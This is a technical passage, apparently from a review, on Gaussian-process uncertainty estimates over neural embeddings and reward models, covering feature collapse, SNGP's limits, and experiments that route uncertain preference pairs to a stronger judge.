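Some embedding coordinates have far larger values than the rest. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reviews work on these outlier dimensions, including "massive activations" with values in the thousands in large language models. Their effect depends on whether their values vary between inputs.

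Suppose one coordinate is always 1,000 and the other 4,095 are standard normal. The cosine between any two embeddings is then about 0.996, so the embeddings lie in a narrow cone. The constant coordinate creates this cone but adds nothing to the distance between embeddings.

Now suppose that the large coordinate varies, with a standard deviation of 100. It accounts for about 70% of the total variance, and d_eff falls from 4,096 to about 2. The distances no longer concentrate, but they mostly reflect that one coordinate. Adding 0.5 to every coordinate raised the mean squared distance by 11 standard deviations in the earlier example, but raises it by only 0.07 here. The AUROC of a detector based on that distance drops from almost 1 to about 0.57. Distances can therefore vary widely and still be nearly useless for detection, and a test for concentration alone would miss the problem.

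Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation solves this, and *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* notes that earlier researchers repaired cosine similarity the same way. The paper itself finds that measures based on ranks or absolute differences beat cosine on crowded embeddings, because a few coordinates can't dominate them. But standardizing gives coordinates containing only noise as much weight as any other.

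### Feature collapse

If a network gives an unfamiliar input the same embedding as a familiar one, any kernel on the embeddings gives both inputs the same covariances, so the Gaussian process gives them the same variance. This problem, called feature collapse, can happen as easily in two dimensions as in 4,096. Low intrinsic dimension protects against distance concentration, but it may make feature collapse more likely, because a network that keeps fewer directions leaves fewer ways for a new input to differ.

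van Amersfoort and colleagues show collapse in a small example. They trained a classifier to separate two clusters of points in a plane, then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. An unconstrained network squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and a point far from both clusters landed among the training data. For the classifier this was harmless, because only the position along the line affected the label.

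They also explain why training a network together with a Gaussian process can make collapse worse. The training objective contains a penalty of the form

log det(K + σ²I)

which is smallest when the rows of K are nearly identical. Once the model fits the data well, the network can improve the objective further by moving embeddings closer together. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) still names feature collapse as a cause of overconfidence in such models.

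Fitting a Gaussian process to an already trained reward model avoids this pressure, because the embeddings stay fixed. But nothing in the preference loss makes the network keep information that didn't help predict the raters' choices. If a reward model embedded a French translation almost exactly where it embedded the English original, the variance could not flag the translation as unfamiliar. The missing warning would matter because Razin and colleagues found that reward models often score translations unreliably.

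The strongest experimental evidence from van Amersfoort and colleagues concerns two existing methods that train a network and a Gaussian process together. The familiar images were small photographs in ten classes from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and the unfamiliar ones were photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset.

| Method | AUROC with distance constraint | AUROC without |
|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 0.959 | 0.498 |
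| GPDNN | 0.958 | 0.876 |

Without the constraint, SV-DKL did no better than chance, although it classified 93.6% of familiar images correctly. However, the constrained models used a Wide ResNet and the unconstrained ones used VGG-19, an older network without residual connections, so some of the difference may come from the architecture. The large gap between the two unconstrained methods shows that the details of the Gaussian process matter too.

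### How SNGP tries to preserve distances

SNGP, the method that Xu and colleagues apply to reward models, has one component to prevent collapse and another to compute the variance. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced it, and Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, give the full account. They want the network h to satisfy a two-sided condition:

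L₁ · D(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · D(x, x′)

where D is a meaningful distance between inputs and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower bound prevents collapse, because inputs that differ must have different embeddings. The upper bound keeps trivial changes to an input from moving its embedding far.

Residual connections make the condition easier to meet. A residual block adds a correction g(x) to its input instead of replacing the input. If g stretches no distance by more than a factor α below 1, it can cancel at most a fraction α of the difference between two inputs, so at least 1 − α of the difference survives. After m blocks the bounds are

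L₁ = (1 − α)ᵐ and L₂ = (1 + α)ᵐ

Liu and colleagues use spectral normalization to limit α. At each training step they estimate the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch any vector. If that factor exceeds a chosen limit c, they scale the matrix down so that the factor equals c.

The guarantee is weak in practice. With twelve blocks and α = 0.95, L₁ is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ and L₂ is about 3,000, so distances can collapse almost completely. With α = 0.1 the bounds are a useful 0.28 and 3.1, but Liu and colleagues warn that strict limits push each block toward leaving its input unchanged and hurt accuracy. Their image networks use c = 6, where the theorem gives no positive lower bound. They attribute the need for this large value to imprecise control of convolutional layers. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also point out that SNGP leaves batch normalization layers unconstrained, and that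 these can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12.

For text, Liu and colleagues constrained only one dense layer placed after BERT. They argue that pretraining already makes BERT's embeddings preserve distance and that further constraints could do harm. A reward model also starts from a pretrained network, but training on preferences could partly undo this distance preservation.

Spectral normalization helps the network preserve distances between input vectors, such as pixel values, but the condition requires it to preserve distances in meaning. Adding "not" to a response barely changes the text but may reverse its meaning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between the two distances is complicated.

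### Why finitely many features limit the variance

An exact Gaussian process must invert a matrix with one row per training input. SNGP avoids this with random features, which replace the kernel by a fixed number D of cosines. Each embedding h becomes

φ(h) = √(2/D) · cos(Wh + b)

where W contains random normal numbers divided by the length scale and b contains random angles. The dot product φ(h)·φ(h′) then equals the Gaussian kernel on average. The Gaussian process becomes a linear model with D unknown weights. In the compact form that *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) gives, its variance is

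v(x) = φᵀ(ΨᵀΨ + I)⁻¹φ

where the rows of Ψ are the training inputs' features. For preference data, each row also has a factor of √(p(1 − p)), as in Laplace's approximation.

The approximation is good for nearby inputs and poor for distant ones. With D = 1,024, which Liu and colleagues used in most of their experiments, two very distant embeddings have a correlation of about ±0.03 instead of 0. One such error is harmless, but the errors add up over a large dataset. Put another way, the model has only D weights to learn, and once the training data determine all of them, no uncertainty remains about any input, however far away.

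The size of this effect is easy to bound. At a very distant input the cosines are essentially random, so the variance there is roughly the average remaining variance of the D weights. If each weight starts with a variance of 1, that average can be as low as

1 / (1 + n/(4D))

for n preference comparisons, since each has an effective noise variance of at least 4.

| Comparisons | Lowest variance, D = 1,024 | Lowest variance, D = 2,048 |
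|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 62,000 | 0.062 | 0.117 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

The variance reaches this minimum when the training features spread evenly over all D directions. This happens if the length scale is too short, because the training inputs' cosines are then random as well. Such a length scale would return an exact Gaussian process to its prior everywhere, but with 62,000 comparisons it gives SNGP a low variance of about 0.06 for familiar and distant inputs alike. If the training embeddings lie closer together, their features occupy fewer directions and a distant input keeps more of its variance.

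van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrate the limit on a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the data. With 1,000 training points, SNGP was very uncertain in the gap. With a million points from the same distribution, its uncertainty there was indistinguishable from its uncertainty among the data. Their own method, DUE, instead summarizes the training set with a small number of representative points, called inducing points, and keeps the exact kernel. Its uncertainty in the gap stayed about the same with 1,000 points and with a million.

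*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, nevertheless ranks SNGP among the strongest single-model methods. But most of the experiments behind that reputation didn't evaluate the variance on its own.

### SNGP on images and text

Liu and colleagues trained each image classifier ten times from different random seeds. They also tested a BERT model that sorts requests to a chatbot into 150 services. The unfamiliar inputs for this model were 1,500 requests that fit none of those services. The table gives AUROC for an ordinary network, the same network with only the Gaussian-process layer, full SNGP, and an ensemble of ten ordinary networks.

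| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Ordinary | Gaussian-process layer | SNGP | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.946 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-100 and SVHN | 0.799 | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.797 | 0.798 | 0.814 |
| Chatbot requests | 0.897 | 0.941 | 0.969 | 0.964 |

The Gaussian-process layer helped in every row. Spectral normalization helped more on text than on images, where it added almost nothing, as expected with such a loose limit. On a fifth dataset, which contained DNA from 10 familiar and 60 unfamiliar classes of bacteria, all the methods did poorly. The ordinary network scored 0.640 and SNGP scored 0.672.

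However, these results use the highest class probability as the score, not the variance. SNGP divides each class score by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance, before converting the scores to probabilities, so a high variance makes the prediction less confident. But an input near the boundary between two classes also gets a low maximum probability, even when its variance is low. A reward model has no classes, so the variance would have to identify unfamiliar inputs without help from class probabilities.

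Liu and colleagues used a length scale of ℓ = 2 throughout and found that changing it made little difference, but this may not hold for a reward model that has already been trained. They suggest that the network adjusts its embeddings to suit the kernel during training. When a Gaussian process is fitted to a finished model, the embeddings are fixed, so the length scale has to suit the distances they already have.

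### A detector with 32 coordinates

In *Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection with Gaussian Processes*, Chen, Sung and colleagues (2024) come closer to that arrangement. They first train an image classifier, then fit a separate Gaussian process for each class to predict that class's score from one of the classifier's inner layers. They compare a new image's predicted mean and variance with those of familiar images, and they choose the threshold for flagging an image as unfamiliar using familiar images alone.

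When the familiar data were handwritten digits and the threshold accepted about 95% of them, the detector rejected 76% of clothing images and nearly all images from three less similar datasets. When the familiar data were ImageNet photographs, it rejected only 18% to 51% of images from six other datasets.

These results provide little evidence about high dimensions, because the inner layer had only 32 coordinates. Chen and colleagues chose that size to balance computing time against accuracy, and they recommend using as many coordinates as possible without making the Gaussian process less accurate.

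Their AUROC figures also can't be compared fairly with those of the rival methods. In the clothing test, the detector classified 95.46% of familiar and 75.56% of unfamiliar images correctly. The average of the two is 85.51%, exactly the reported AUROC, and the other entries follow the same pattern. The reported figures therefore describe performance at one threshold, while a true AUROC covers all thresholds.

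The comparison with Mahalanobis distance has a different problem, which is that the test on digits put Mahalanobis distance at a disadvantage and the test on ImageNet gave it an advantage. On digits, Chen and colleagues averaged its results over many untuned settings, and it rejected 34% of clothing images and none from the other datasets. On ImageNet, they tuned it with labeled examples of unfamiliar images, and it rejected more images than the Gaussian process did on five of the six datasets.

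### Mahalanobis distance on the same embeddings

A fairer comparison would use the same embeddings and change only the score. If distances between embeddings were too similar to be informative, every score based on those distances should fail.

Liu and colleagues provide part of such a comparison. They computed the Mahalanobis distance from each image's embedding to the nearest class mean, for ordinary networks and for SNGP. They also computed a relative version, which subtracts the embedding's distance to the training data as a whole to cancel variation unrelated to the classes.

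| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Ordinary network, Mahalanobis | SNGP, Mahalanobis | SNGP, relative Mahalanobis | SNGP, class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.891 | 0.742 | 0.899 | 0.905 |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 0.780 | 0.576 | 0.804 | 0.798 |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.959 | 0.915 | 0.931 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-100 and SVHN | 0.764 | 0.533 | 0.712 | 0.846 |

Both kinds of network are Wide ResNets whose embeddings have 640 coordinates. On the ordinary network, Mahalanobis distance did about as well as the class probability. On SNGP it did much worse, and in the last row it was barely better than chance. The number of coordinates can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both networks.

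The Gaussian-process layer seems to be responsible. Networks with that layer but without spectral normalization had the same problem, and networks with only spectral normalization did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that training with the layer preserves background features, which then dominate the raw distance. Consistent with this explanation, the relative version removes most of the loss in the first two rows. This resembles the problem of irrelevant coordinates that Zimek and colleagues describe.

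So distance-based detection can succeed with 640 coordinates, and where it fails, the cause appears to be the directions the network keeps. Unlike an ordinary kernel with one length scale, a Mahalanobis distance rescales those directions. But DUE, the constrained GPDNN in the earlier table, uses an ordinary kernel on embeddings that also have 640 coordinates, and its AUROC is 0.958. That is strong evidence that concentration need not defeat distance kernels on learned embeddings of this size.

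Still, classifiers are a favorable case, because training pulls the embeddings of each class into a cluster, and a new image's embedding can fall outside all of them. A reward model learns a single scale from better to worse, so its embeddings of familiar inputs may not form clusters with empty space between them.

### The choice of kernel

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, use exact Gaussian processes to show that whether the variance warns of unfamiliar inputs depends on the kernel. With 20 training points in two clusters on a plane, a Gaussian kernel gave low variance near the clusters and high variance elsewhere. The kernel of an infinitely wide neural network with ReLU units, the most common kind, fitted the data well, but its variance did not follow the location of the data. This kernel's prior variance isn't constant,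 and its covariances don't depend simply on distance.

The next experiments used 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Each Gaussian process learned from 1,000 images to tell two digits apart, and the unfamiliar images showed either the other eight digits or clothing.

| Kernel | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, ℓ = 1 | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| Gaussian, ℓ = 5 | 0.892 | 0.979 |
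| Gaussian, ℓ = 10 | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| Infinitely wide ReLU network | 0.884 | 0.995 |

A longer length scale helped, as the second view predicts, and even the shortest one did far better than chance. The ReLU kernel, which had looked poor in two dimensions, did as well as the Gaussian kernel. Two-dimensional plots of variance are therefore an unreliable guide to which kernel will work on real data.

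No length scale separated all the familiar images from all the unfamiliar ones. When ℓ was short, some familiar test images fell outside the region of low variance, and when it was long, some unfamiliar images fell inside. D'Angelo and Henning attribute this to some unfamiliar images being closer to the training data than some familiar test images are. A detector based on the distance to the nearest training image would also rank those images in the wrong order. Pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity, and they suggest that a better one might solve the problem. Learned embeddings may provide one if they don't collapse.

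Their last result compares two kernels, one Gaussian and one periodic, fitted to the same 35 noisy observations of a sine wave. The periodic kernel had a higher marginal likelihood and about half the test error, but its predictive variance stayed low far beyond the data because it assumes that the pattern repeats. That low variance is justified only if the pattern does continue; otherwise, it gives no warning that the predictions are unreliable. A developer who picks the kernel that best predicts held-out preferences could likewise gain accuracy and lose the warning without noticing, since held-out preferences come from the familiar distribution.

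## What experiments on reward models show

Xu and colleagues ran the closest test of the three views on an actual reward model. They put an SNGP layer on a language model with 4,096-dimensional embeddings and sent the comparisons with the highest variance to a stronger judge. The variance was higher on unfamiliar data and helped to find errors. Their published settings also let us calculate what the uncertainty scores would have been if the variance had returned to its prior, and the observed scores are far from those values.

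### An SNGP model that scores pairs

Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, on 6,766 of the 7,118 human comparisons in the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset and held out the other 352. The model takes the prompt and both responses as one text. Its embedding is the vector of 4,096 hidden activations at the last token, and the SNGP layer uses 4,096 random cosine features of that vector to estimate the reward difference between the responses. To counter any bias toward the first response, they trained on each pair in both orders (13,532 inputs) and averaged the two orders at test time.

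Their reason for scoring pairs was the free constant in each prompt's scores. It lets members of an ensemble disagree about a score merely because they settled on different constants, and it makes a sensible prior hard to choose. Reinforcement learning can do without single scores anyway. The training method they use, RLOO, samples K responses to a prompt and rewards response i according to its advantage over the others:

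Aᵢ = (1 / (K − 1)) · Σⱼ (r(yᵢ) − r(yⱼ))

Only differences appear in this formula, so a model of pairs can supply everything it needs.

The SNGP layer lowered accuracy on held-out comparisons only slightly, from 80.1% for the same network with an ordinary linear head to 79.3%. On two public benchmarks, the gap was also under one percentage point. However, Xu and colleagues applied spectral normalization only in the last transformer block, so the earlier blocks had no constraint against feature collapse.

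### Higher uncertainty on unfamiliar pairs

The uncertainty score is

u = √(1 + λv), with λ = 10

where v is the Gaussian-process variance. The lowest possible score is 1. The model divides the raw reward difference by u, as SNGP classifiers do with class scores.

The unfamiliar data were RewardBench and RM-Bench. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench has 11,943 pairs, often designed to match a good response in a plain style with a worse one in an attractive style. Xu and colleagues found higher average uncertainty on both benchmarks than on either the training or held-out pairs from HelpSteer2. The gap remained when they compared pairs with similar predicted reward differences, so it arises not only because those differences are smaller in the benchmarks.

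Xu and colleagues report no AUROC for distinguishing familiar from unfamiliar data, and averages can differ while the distributions overlap heavily. On their conference poster, they plot average scores for both kinds of data within a narrow range, between about 1.20 and 1.40.

The poster also reports rank correlations between uncertainty and accuracy of −0.21 on RewardBench and −0.23 on RM-Bench. These are hard to interpret because the largest possible rank correlation with a right-or-wrong outcome depends on how common errors are. At the model's accuracies of 87.3% and 68.0%, they correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.68 and 0.64 for detecting errors, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one about two times in three. The correlations are statistically significant, with p-values below 10⁻²⁹ and 10⁻¹³⁶, but uncertainty is a weak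 signal of error for individual pairs.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A weak signal can still help decide which pairs are worth paying another model to judge. Xu and colleagues sent every pair whose score exceeded a threshold to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out an argument before giving its verdict. For comparison, they sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The accuracies below are averages over each benchmark's four categories.

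| Threshold for u | RewardBench pairs sent | By uncertainty | At random | RM-Bench pairs sent | By uncertainty | At random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None sent | 0% | 87.3% | – | 0% | 68.0% | – |
| 1.45 | 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| 1.40 | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 1.35 | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 1.30 | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
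| All sent | 100% | 92.3% | – | 100% | 88.1% | – |

Selecting pairs by uncertainty beat selecting them at random at every threshold. On RewardBench, sending 42.5% of the pairs to the judge gave 86% of the improvement from sending them all, and on RM-Bench, sending 44.1% gave 69%. The judge took longer on the uncertain pairs, which Xu and colleagues read as a sign that those pairs were harder. Even so, uncertainty-based routing reached 89.2% on RewardBench in 245 seconds, while random routing took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

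The gain varied by category. With a threshold of 1.30, accuracy on RM-Bench mathematics rose from 59.5% to 83.5%, against 76.8% for random routing, and code improved by a similar amount. On RewardBench's safety pairs, random routing did better, at 91.6% against 90.0%. Much of the overall gain may therefore come from identifying whole subjects where the reward model is weak. Sending all mathematics and code to the judge might achieve a good part of it, and so might sending the pairs with the smallest predicted reward difference. Random selection is the only baseline, so the experiment can't show how much a distance-based variance adds to signals that take less compute.

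The first columns for each benchmark also show that RewardBench and RM-Bench have almost the same share of pairs above every threshold, yet the model makes 2.5 times as many errors on RM-Bench. The variance hardly reflects whatever makes RM-Bench harder. This is consistent with the difficulty coming from small differences in content, presented in styles that the model may have seen often.

### The effect on reinforcement learning

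Xu and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the routed rewards on about 19,500 prompts, with four responses to each. They converted the judge's verdict to a reward difference of 2, 0 or −2. The table gives the results on three chat benchmarks. They report confidence intervals only for Arena-Hard.

| Pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | MT-Bench score |
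|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% (26.2 to 29.7) | 25.40% | 7.65 |
| 6.6%, by uncertainty | 28.9% (26.5 to 30.6) | 26.28% | 7.65 |
| 6.4%, at random | 26.5% (25.0 to 28.0) | 25.70% | 7.71 |
| 9.0%, by uncertainty | 28.9% (26.9 to 30.9) | 26.34% | 7.63 |
| 9.3%, at random | 27.7% (25.9 to 29.6) | 25.14% | 7.41 |
| 18.3%, by uncertainty | 29.8% (27.6 to 31.7) | 26.45% | 7.71 |
| 17.5%, at random | 28.5% (26.5 to 30.3) | 25.98% | 7.45 |

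The downstream results are only weak evidence in favor of uncertainty-based routing. It beat random routing in eight of the nine comparisons and lost on MT-Bench at the smallest budget, but every pair of Arena-Hard intervals overlaps, and the gain over sending nothing to the judge is at most 1.7 points. Each row is apparently a single training run, so the intervals don't include variation between runs. Random routing twice did worse on Arena-Hard than no routing, although it replaced some of the reward model's verdicts with those of a better judge. This suggests that chance differences between runs are about as large as the effect being measured.

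Only 18.3% of the sampled pairs had a score above 1.20, whereas 42.5% of RewardBench pairs scored above 1.30. Most of the responses that reinforcement learning produced were near or below the bottom of the range on the poster, so by this measure they were familiar. They may well have been familiar, since one training run over these prompts doesn't change a language model very much. A longer or more aggressive run would be a harder test of whether the variance works as a warning during training.

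### Did the variance return to its prior?

Xu and colleagues don't address this question, but their equations and settings allow an answer. What follows is a calculation from those settings, not a result they report. They compute the variance as

v(x) = φᵀP⁻¹φ, with P = τI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ

Here φ is the vector of 4,096 random features for the new pair, φᵢ is the vector for training input i, pᵢ is the predicted probability of the rater's choice, and τ = 0.001. Each feature vector has a norm of about 1.

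Before any data, P is just τI. The prior variance is therefore 1/τ = 1,000, and the uncertainty score is √(1 + 10 × 1,000), or about 100. The routing thresholds are far below this:

| Score u | Variance v | Share of the prior variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 0.044 | 0.004% |
| 1.30 | 0.069 | 0.007% |
| 1.45 | 0.110 | 0.011% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100% |

About 98% of the pairs in both benchmarks scored below 1.45, which appears to rule out a return to the prior.

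The comparison isn't quite fair to the first view, because random features stop the variance from returning to its prior even when the exact kernel would let it return. The comparison should use the score this model would produce if all the true similarities were near zero.

In that case the cosines are effectively random, and the training inputs spread over all 4,096 directions. Each input adds at most 1/4 to the sum of P's diagonal entries, because p(1 − p) can't exceed 1/4. The 13,532 inputs together add at most 3,383, an average of 0.83 per direction. If they spread perfectly evenly, the variance at a new input is

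1 / (0.001 + 0.83) ≈ 1.2

and any unevenness makes the average larger. The score would therefore average at least about √(1 + 10 × 1.2) = 3.6. Truly random features are somewhat uneven, and allowing for this gives a variance nearer 1.7 and a score of about 4.3.

The observed scores, mostly between 1 and 1.45, are much too low for this, so the embeddings must lie close enough together, relative to the length scale, for training inputs to be informative about one another and about the benchmark pairs. The failure predicted by the first view did not happen in this model, even though its embeddings have 4,096 coordinates.

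We can use the same equations to estimate how similar the embeddings are to each other. The sum of each training input's variance times its weight pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the number of feature weights that the data effectively determine. With an average score of 1.40 on the training pairs, the top of the plotted range, this sum is at most 3,383 × 0.096, or about 325. So the training features occupy at most a few hundred of the 4,096 directions, whereas they would occupy almost all of them if the similarities were near zero.

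This result is surprising given the length scale. The random weights inside the cosines have a standard deviation of 1, so ℓ = 1, and every similarity would vanish at that length scale if the coordinates were independent standard normals. Training may have adapted the embeddings to the kernel, as Liu and colleagues suggest, so the result is no reason to trust a length scale of 1 on a finished reward model.

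### What the calculation assumes

The result depends on the code matching the published equations, and implementations of SNGP differ. Xu and colleagues follow Google's version of SNGP for BERT. A related layer, in TensorFlow's *official/nlp/modeling/layers/gaussian_process.py*, multiplies the variance by τ at the end, which makes the prior variance 1 instead of 1,000. It can also replace the sum over training inputs with a moving average, in which the influence of τ gradually fades. The usage example in Xu and colleagues' released code sets the kernel amplitude to 0.1, while the paper gives 1. These choices change the predicted scores substantially.

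| Version of the variance | Score before any data | Average score if all similarities were near zero |
|---|---|---|
| Published equations | 100 | At least 3.6 |
| Amplitude of 0.1 | 10 | At least 3.4 |
| Multiplied by τ | 3.3 | About 1.01 |
| Multiplied by τ, with a moving average | 3.3 | At least 3.4 |

None of the values in the last column falls between 1.20 and 1.45, so the conclusion about near-zero similarities holds in all four versions. If the code had summed over all three passes through the data instead of only the last, the bound would fall from 3.6 to 2.2, and the conclusion would still hold.

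The third version conflicts with the plotted scores for another reason. A score of 1.20 on training pairs would require φᵀP⁻¹φ to be 44. Since the data can't determine more than 4,096 weights, the average of p(1 − p) would then have to be below 0.007, so the model would have to give one response a probability above 99% in nearly every comparison. But the reward differences on the poster run from about −2 to 2, which corresponds to probabilities between 12% and 88%.

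The choice of version matters more for the third view. Under the published equations, the variance on unfamiliar pairs is about 0.01% of the prior variance, while under TensorFlow's scaling the same scores would leave 4% to 11%. Even the 0.01% figure is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it looks, because the prior was far too wide to begin with. Its variance of 1,000 means a standard deviation of 32 for a reward difference that rarely exceeds 2, and τ is there largely to keep the matrix invertible. The remaining variance of 0.1 means a standard deviation of about 0.3, which isn't an unreasonable margin of error.

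The value of λ is a better sign that the variance was small for practical purposes. SNGP usually divides by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance, so a variance of 0.11 would shrink a reward difference by only 2%. Xu and colleagues replace π/8 with a λ about 25 times as large, which shrinks the difference by 31%. This doesn't affect routing, which depends only on the order of the scores, but a method that uses the size of the variance would need a correction like this.

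### RewardUQ and the Bayesian linear head

A Bayesian linear head avoids the length scale altogether. *RewardUQ* compares one with three other methods:

- an ensemble of small neural networks, all reading the same fixed embedding;
- an ensemble of LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify every layer of the language model;
- dropout, which switches off random activations at test time and measures how much an implicit reward changes, with the reward computed from how far preference training has shifted the language model's probabilities.

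For the linear head, the uncertainty of a response with embedding z is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = Σᵢ (zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻)(zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻)ᵀ + λI

where zᵢ⁺ and zᵢ⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses in comparison i, and λ is now the strength of the prior on the weights. Up to a constant factor, this is a regularized Mahalanobis distance, measured from zero against the spread of those differences.

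The experiments started from either general-purpose Qwen 3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or Skywork-Reward-V2 models. The latter are versions of Qwen 3 with up to 8 billion parameters, already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The training data were a Skywork dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, a dataset of about 273,000 from the Tulu 3 project, and UltraFeedback. All the tests used RewardBench.

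To rank the methods, *RewardUQ* gives each response an interval around its reward, with a width proportional to u. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. Let W be the share of correct predictions, CT the share that are confident and correct, and CF the share that are confident and wrong. The ranking score is

CT / (W + α(1 − W)) − CF / ((1 − W) + αW), with α = 0.2

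A higher α gives more weight to overall accuracy and a lower one to confidence being in the right places.

The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on UltraFeedback, and *RewardUQ* does not recommend either. The starting model mattered more than the method. The Bayesian head and the small-network ensemble both leave the embeddings fixed, and both did much better on Skywork's reward-tuned models. On general-purpose Qwen 3, they fell behind the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which can adapt the whole network. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to greater overconfidence.

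It is tempting to read the linear head's success as evidence that a Gaussian process gives good warnings on reward-model embeddings. The ranking score can't support that. Suppose a method gave every response exactly the same uncertainty, as a Gaussian process does when its variance returns to the prior. A prediction would then be confident whenever the two rewards were far enough apart. If 80% of predictions were correct overall, and the half with the largest reward differences were 95% correct, the ranking score would be

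0.475 / 0.84 − 0.025 / 0.36 ≈ 0.50

If the same number of confident predictions were distributed at random, the score would be only 0.20. The size of the reward difference can therefore produce a respectable score even when the variance carries no information.

Using separate intervals causes a second problem. Two responses to one prompt usually share much of their embedding, and the shared part cancels when a rater compares them. Training can't reduce uncertainty along a direction that always cancels, and this uncertainty widens both intervals without making the comparison less certain. Suppose each reward has a remaining variance of 1 and the two have a covariance of 0.9. Their difference has a variance of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.45, but the overlap rule adds the two standard deviations and gets 2. An unusual prompt could therefore make an easy choice look uncertain. The shared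 part of the reward is the same free constant that led Xu and colleagues to score pairs.

*RewardUQ* also includes no Gaussian or Matérn kernel, so distance concentration can't directly affect its results. Nor does it compare uncertainty on RewardBench with uncertainty on held-out training data, as a test of out-of-distribution detection would need to. Its most useful finding here is that fixed-embedding methods improve greatly with a reward-tuned starting model. This suggests that the choice of directions in the embedding deserves as much attention as the formula that turns them into a variance. However, some of the improvement may be in accuracy, since the ranking score depends on accuracy as well as the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

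### Related methods on learned embeddings

Several recent reward models have a Gaussian somewhere in them without being Gaussian processes. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) adds two output heads to a language model, one for the mean of the reward and one for its standard deviation. Its loss lowers the standard deviation on training comparisons that the model gets right and raises it on those it gets wrong. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* describes a model of the same kind, whose likelihood depends on

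(r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)

where the s terms are the standard deviations. Doubling every reward and every standard deviation leaves this ratio unchanged, so comparisons alone can't even fix the overall level of the uncertainty.

Other methods do use a linear kernel. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies Laplace's approximation to only the last layer's roughly 512 parameters in a trained reward model and keeps the rest of the language model frozen. It uses the resulting uncertainty to choose which comparisons to show people next.

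*Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same variance for the opposite purpose, to favor unfamiliar steps. Its search program builds solutions to mathematics problems step by step, picking the steps with the highest reward plus a multiple of the uncertainty. The variance is measured against the embeddings of steps the search has already explored, not against the reward model's training data, so high variance means that a step differs from what this search has tried. The program reached 77.5% on the MATH dataset, compared with 72.8% for a single attempt and 76.2% for a majority vote over several attempts. On grade-school problems, it scored 83.0%, below the majority vote's 87.4%. These comparisons don't show how much the variance contributed to the results.

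The nearest evidence on a Gaussian kernel over fixed, high-dimensional embeddings comes from robotics. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) attach a Gaussian process to a trained robot controller without retraining it. The controller takes camera images and a written instruction. One version averages the activations for each camera and for the instruction, then appends the robot's own state, giving 2,888 numbers. They reduce these to the 512 directions of greatest variation and rescale them so that the training data vary about equally in every direction, which turns ordinary distance into a regularized Mahalanobis distance.

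They then choose the length scale ℓ so that the kernel equals 0.5 at the median distance from a training input to its k-th nearest neighbor, where k is about the square root of the number of training inputs. This rule closely follows the second view. Even in the worst case for concentration, with 512 independent, normal rescaled coordinates, 10,000 training inputs would give ℓ ≈ 25, or about 1.1√d, and two typical inputs would have a correlation of about 0.45.

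The variance worked about as well as disagreement between two separately trained controllers for ranking tasks by failure rate and choosing which new demonstrations to collect, and it took as little as a fiftieth of the time to compute. When Keller and colleagues altered the camera view, the instruction or the robot's state, their uncertainty scores were at least as sensitive to most of the changes as the two-controller scores were. So a distance kernel with a sensible length scale can give useful warnings on the fixed embeddings of a finished model, at least in 512 dimensions. Keller and colleagues add that the standard test mostly measures how well a score recognizes which tasks the training data cover, and only weakly tests how well it ranks situations within a task. The routing gains on mathematics and code may also come mostly from recognizing which tasks the training data cover.

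### Preference learning with a few features

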